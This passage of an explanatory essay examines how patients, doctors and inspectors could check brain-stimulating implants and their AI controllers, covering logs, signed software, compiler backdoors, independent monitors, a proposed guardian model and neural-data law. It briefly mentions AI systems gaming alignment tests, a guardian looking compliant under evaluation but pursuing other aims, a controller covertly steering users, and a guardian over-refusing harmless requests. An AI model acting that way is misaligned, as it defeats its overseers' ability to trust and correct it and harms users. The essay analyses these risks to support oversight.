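Few people would wear scalp electrodes all the time, but they could record on randomly chosen days. If a device misbehaved on one day in ten, 16 such recordings would have an 81% chance of including at least one of the bad days, assuming the controller cannot tell when someone is recording. Even one day of recording can help check the device's log. If the log lists 300 bursts for that day and the recorder detects 320, the manufacturer would need to explain the difference.

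### Logs and signed software

Many stimulators already keep some record of what they do. Sarah's device, a NeuroPace model developed for epilepsy, counts how often it detects its target signal and how often it stimulates, and stores short samples of brain activity. An implant has limited memory, so a full history exists only if somebody regularly copies the data to another computer.

A log's value as evidence also depends on where in the system it was recorded. *Security in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (López Bernal, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2020) describes stimulation as a series of steps. An application sets a general aim, such as treating a certain brain region. Software turns this into a pattern of stimulation, a further step converts the pattern into voltages and timings, and the electrodes deliver them. A log from the middle of this process records commands rather than the current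 delivered, so if a wire has broken, it may include a burst that never reached the brain.

Engineers can make a log hard to alter unnoticed by using hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data, and changing even one character of the data changes the hash. If each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, deleting or editing an entry changes every later hash. Someone outside the device who has kept a recent hash can then detect the change. However, this doesn't reveal entries that were false when the device wrote them.

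Fingerprints can also protect the software. The manufacturer calculates one for the approved program and signs it with a secret digital key, and the device runs only programs with a valid signature. An inspector can compare the fingerprint of the program on the device with the approved one. If the comparison can be trusted, a match shows that nobody has replaced the program. A signature proves where software came from but not whether it is any good, so the person must still trust the people who hold the key and those who reviewed the program.

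A learning controller is harder to inspect. Its program can stay the same for years while the numbers it has learned, which determine when it stimulates, change every night. An inspector could fingerprint those numbers too, but the result would be different each time, and there would be no approved version to compare it with.

### Why a device cannot vouch for itself

Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained the problem with such checks in "Reflections on Trusting Trust", a lecture published in 1984. Programmers write software as readable source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into machine instructions. Thompson described a compiler with a hidden change: whenever it translated the program that checks users' passwords, it made that program also accept a password only he knew.

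Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice this change, so Thompson added another, which made the altered compiler insert both changes into any compiler it translated. He could then restore the original source code, and every later compiler made with the altered one would still contain the trick. Nobody could find it by reading the source of the compiler or of the password program. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that the same trick could be hidden at lower levels, down to the instructions built into the hardware.

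The same problem arises when a doctor requests an implant's fingerprint or log, because the software that reports them is part of what the doctor is checking. An altered device could send the approved fingerprint and a log showing nothing wrong, and repeating the request or requesting more detail would not help.

An inspector can get around this problem by comparing the suspect software with something independent. David Wheeler, a computer scientist, later developed such a test for compilers. The inspector translates the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, uses the result to translate the same source code again, and compares the final result, bit by bit, with the suspect compiler. If they match, the suspect compiler does what its source code describes, unless the unrelated compiler contains the same trick. The inspector still has to trust the unrelated compiler, but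 an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in the same way to avoid detection.

A monitor built by a different company, with its own sensor, battery and memory, could provide a similar check on an implant. It would measure the current on the lead and could cut it off if it exceeded a limit. A rule such as "no more than 300 bursts a day, none above one milliampere" is short enough for an engineer to examine completely, which nobody could do with a large neural network. The monitor would catch faults, excessive doses and false logs. It would miss a controller that stays within the limits but uses the permitted current for the wrong purpose, as in the earlier example of a device that gradually moved its one unit of stimulation from treatment to mood. The patient would also have to trust the monitor's maker, and a faulty chip used in both devices could make them fail together.

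### From the current to the reason for it

To find out what the current did, someone has to compare the person with and without it, as in the spender's trial, because even a perfect log of the current doesn't show its effect. They can use the log to choose which hours to compare.

It is even harder to establish why the controller stimulates when it does. If it follows a fixed rule like Sarah's, an inspector can read the rule and ask the doctors why they chose it. For a large learned controller, the inspector could run a copy on recorded brain activity and change one thing at a time. If the copy stimulates more when the person is on one company's website, although every sign of distress is the same, then the website is affecting the stimulation in a way that no log of the real device would show.

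Tests like these cannot rule out rare failures. By a standard rule of thumb, n tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. So 10,000 clean tests would still allow a rate of about 3 in 10,000. A device that fires 300 times a day delivers 109,500 bursts a year, of which about 33 could be wrong at that rate. This estimate holds only if the tests resemble real life and the controller behaves the same way in both.

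AI companies already face this problem with systems that aren't connected to a brain. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the conclusion was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of their training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

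The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or black out any part of it, though it removed nothing. Even so, the review is useful evidence about implants, because AI developers are unusually well placed to inspect their models. They can read what a model writes and rerun it thousands of times without risk to a patient. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

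These difficulties don't apply equally to every implant. A controller that sets one number every two seconds, like the one in the Duke trial, offers far fewer ways to hide a purpose than a general-purpose AI model does. An inspector could map its behaviour across most of the situations it is likely to meet. Controllers become more comparable to Anthropic's models as they gain more inputs, more stimulation sites and more scope to plan.

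### Attacks by outsiders

An intruder could steer an implant even if its controller is honest. Security researchers group the dangers by what an intruder could damage, and López Bernal and colleagues use four headings: integrity (nobody has tampered with the data or commands), confidentiality (private information stays private), availability (the device works when the patient needs it) and safety (the patient's physical and mental health). They describe the security of brain-computer interfaces as immature, and note that researchers only recently began to treat it as critical. Most of the defences they list, such as encryption, limits on who may change settings, and alerts to the user, are already used in other computers.

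Some of these defences are poorly suited to implants. Strong encryption drains the battery, and replacing it may require an operation. Strict access controls could also lock out an emergency doctor in another city who needs to switch the device off.

No attack on a patient through an implanted brain stimulator is publicly known. Researchers have found security weaknesses in implants in the laboratory, and manufacturers have had to fix some of them. In 2017, for example, Abbott released a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States because a nearby attacker might have been able to change their settings. The FDA knew of no patient harmed.

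This record is reassuring about crude attacks, since a patient would probably see a doctor if the stimulator suddenly stopped or delivered painful current. It is weaker evidence about subtle attacks, because a patient might not feel a few extra bursts a day, and a device that stores only a daily total would hold little evidence of them.

Good security also does not correct a controller whose owner has given it the wrong goal. An update that made a device favour the manufacturer's interests could be encrypted, carry a valid signature and pass every check designed to keep intruders out.

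### The proposal for a guardian model

Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) propose a safeguard against this kind of disloyalty in BCIs run by brain foundation models. These large AI models learn general patterns from many people's brain recordings and can then adapt to a new person or task. Users of such BCIs face what Bhattacharjee and colleagues call a verification asymmetry. Someone who types the wrong letter sees it on the screen, but a BCI user has no comparable way to check how the model interprets their brain activity. The model works with probabilities, acts within milliseconds and may use signals the person is unaware of.

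The law already deals with relationships in which one side can't check the other. A patient can't easily judge a surgeon's decisions, and a client may not know whether a lawyer has missed something. The law therefore makes some professionals fiduciaries, people who must act in the other person's interest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues want to build three fiduciary duties into the technology:

- Loyalty forbids the system to put profit or a third party's interests above the user's, and requires it to disclose facts that might affect its service.
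- Care requires competent design, testing and monitoring, and support for the user's ability to make informed decisions.
- Confidentiality limits who receives the brain data and for what purpose.

A second AI system, the guardian model, would enforce these duties. The main model would interpret the brain signals and propose an action. Before the action took effect, the guardian would compare it with a written set of principles, then allow, block or redirect it. The guardian would also check every data transfer.

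Their main example is a paralysed person with a robotic arm. The BCI detects activity that prepares a movement before the person is aware of intending to move, and a system designed only for speed might start the arm at that moment. The guardian would let the main model use the early signal to make the arm more responsive, but would block movement until the conscious intention appeared. For a stimulator, a comparable rule might forbid bursts of rewarding stimulation that regularly follow a purchase.

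Doctors, lawyers and ethicists would help train the guardian by judging its decisions in simulated cases. It would also learn from how human fiduciaries handle sensitive information, and testers would then try to trick it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have not built it, but the proposed methods resemble ones that AI companies already use for chatbots.

One advantage of the idea is that software could review 300 bursts a day in time to stop one, which no doctor could do. A duty of loyalty also gives the guardian a different job from the main model, which might otherwise act only to raise a score.

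The guardian gives less protection if the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose one in 1,000 proposed bursts is harmful and the guardian misses 5% of those. Then one in 20,000 proposed bursts is harmful and gets through, which at 300 proposals a day is one about every 67 days. But both models may have learned from the same recordings, and so may miss the same kinds of harm. If the guardian misses half of the harmful proposals for this reason, and 5% of the rest, a harmful burst gets through about every six days.

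Gradual harm is another weakness, because each burst may be acceptable by itself. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the system regularly compare what it decoded from unconscious signals with what the person then consciously does, and recalibrate if the two disagree. This should catch a system that misreads its user, but it could miss one that steers them. If a controller predicts that someone will visit a shop and then makes the visit more attractive, the prediction will come true and the check will find no mismatch.

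A guardian could also be too strict. Bhattacharjee and colleagues worry that it might refuse harmless requests or overrule a choice the user has carefully considered. They suggest it should warn the user instead of refusing, or pause and ask questions if the user seems confused or under pressure. This is sensible for decisions about sharing data, but less reliable for decisions about stimulation that may already have changed the user's answer. Blocking a burst is also not always safe, since some patients with depression became dangerously ill without stimulation.

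### Who checks the guardian

A guardian is itself a trained AI system, so the doubts about the main model apply to it too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that it might learn to look compliant during evaluation but pursue something else once in use. Its developers also set its rules and could loosen them under financial pressure. A second guardian could watch the first, but it would need watching too.

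They therefore treat the guardian as one of five layers of protection. The others are human oversight, binding law, company structures that reward loyalty to users, and international coordination. Independent committees with expertise in neuroscience and AI would examine the system regularly and look for patterns such as subtle nudging. Mathematicians could prove that the software can never break some precise rules, such as "never send raw recordings outside the device". Proving that it always obeys "act in the user's best interest" is much harder, because someone would first have to define that exactly.

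The hardware needs checking as well. A modern processor may combine parts from several suppliers, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that one compromised part could bias the system's output in ways that are hard to detect. If the guardian runs on the same chip as the model it supervises, one such part could corrupt both, as the altered compiler in Thompson's example corrupted both the password program and later compilers.

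Human inspectors need access and the freedom to report what they find. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, among other things, and that independence includes holding no shares in the company they evaluate. An implant manufacturer could give the same access to engineers chosen by a hospital or a patients' organisation. Who chooses them matters, because a company that selects its own inspectors can also decide not to invite them back.

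### What the law protects

A patient who wants to inspect their own device needs its log, and few laws clearly entitle them to it. Since 2023, US law has required companies that seek FDA approval for an internet-capable medical device to have a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses, provide updates, and list the device's software components. These rules help keep intruders out, but they don't give patients a right to know when or why their device fired.

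Other US rules help a little. FDA guidance from 2017 allows manufacturers to give patients the data from their own devices on request, but doesn't require them to. Patients have a legal right to most of the records their doctor or hospital holds, but this helps only if the device's log has reached the clinic. Since 2015, a copyright exemption has also let patients legally bypass digital locks to reach data from their own implants, though they still need the technical skill to do so.

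Most newer laws concern neural data. In 2024, California and Colorado became the first US states to classify it as sensitive personal information, according to Mondaq's *Neural Data Is The Next Frontier In Biometric Privacy*. CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) reports that Connecticut, Montana and Vermont also have some protection. It also describes a Californian bill, close to passing the state Senate in August 2026, that would stop employers from collecting brain data except for safety. Solove (2026) points out in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* that most state laws simply add neural data to an existing list of sensitive data, which he considers insufficient.

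The main problem for someone with a stimulator is how these laws define neural data. A typical bill, in Illinois, defines it as information from measuring the activity of a person's nervous system. In the invented log, the amygdala reading of 62 would be neural data, but the milliampere of stimulation that followed would not, because it is something the device did to the brain. The stimulation record might still count as medical or personal information under other rules.

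The U.S. Senate's *Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act of 2025*, known as the MIND Act, has the same gap. Its definition of neurotechnology includes devices that stimulate or alter the nervous system, but its definition of neural data covers only information obtained by measuring the nervous system. The bill would give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the U.S. consumer protection agency, $10 million and a year to study the subject, including how mental states can be influenced, and to recommend which manipulative practices should be impermissible. Federal agencies would later have to follow new guidance on the neurotechnology they buy or use. The bill would give individuals no new right to learn what a device had done to them. It was still in committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2925 (119th) Bill Overview*.

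The FTC may not be the right agency to oversee implants. It can already pursue companies for unfair or deceptive use of neural data, but Antonopoulos notes in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that it has no power to regulate medical devices directly. The FDA has that power. A company that lied about its stimulator's purpose could therefore face the FTC over the lie and the FDA over the device.

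Chile has gone further. Since 2021 its constitution has required the law to protect brain activity as well as the information that comes from it, so it seems to cover covert stimulation. But the best-known case was about data. In 2023 the Supreme Court ordered the US company Emotiv to delete brain recordings it had collected from a former senator through a headset. The constitution doesn't spell out a right to see a device's log, although a court might find that protecting brain activity requires such a right.

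HeadTopics' *Neurodatos* reports that UNESCO approved the first global ethical framework for neurotechnology in November 2025. The framework covers mental integrity and freedom of thought as well as privacy, but it is a recommendation to governments, so a patient can't use it to demand records from a manufacturer. In Britain, brain data doesn't automatically get the extra legal protection given to the most sensitive kinds of information. Mondaq's *Neurodata On The Regulatory Radar* reports that this surprised the 20 members of the public whom the data protection regulator consulted in 2026, and that they wanted a separate legal category for brain data.

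The EU's Data Act may be more useful to a patient than laws written specifically about the brain. In force for most purposes since September 2025, it gives users of connected products, including medical devices, a right to the data those products generate. This probably includes a log of stimulation. The right doesn't generally extend to what a company infers from the data, so a patient might learn when a controller acted but not why.

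The model law that Bhattacharjee and colleagues drafted would require companies that handle neural data to make substantial decisions by their AI systems explainable, so that regulators, auditors or consumers could find out whether the system had acted in the consumer's best interests. The draft applies to systems that interpret neural data, so it might not cover a stimulator that follows a timer and senses nothing. No government has adopted it.

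Any such right also depends on the manufacturer staying in business. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe an Australian woman with epilepsy whose implant warned her of seizures. The company collapsed, and she had to have the device removed, which she described as "taking away a part of me". If a patient kept a stimulator after its manufacturer closed, they might have a legal right to its log but find nobody who could read it.
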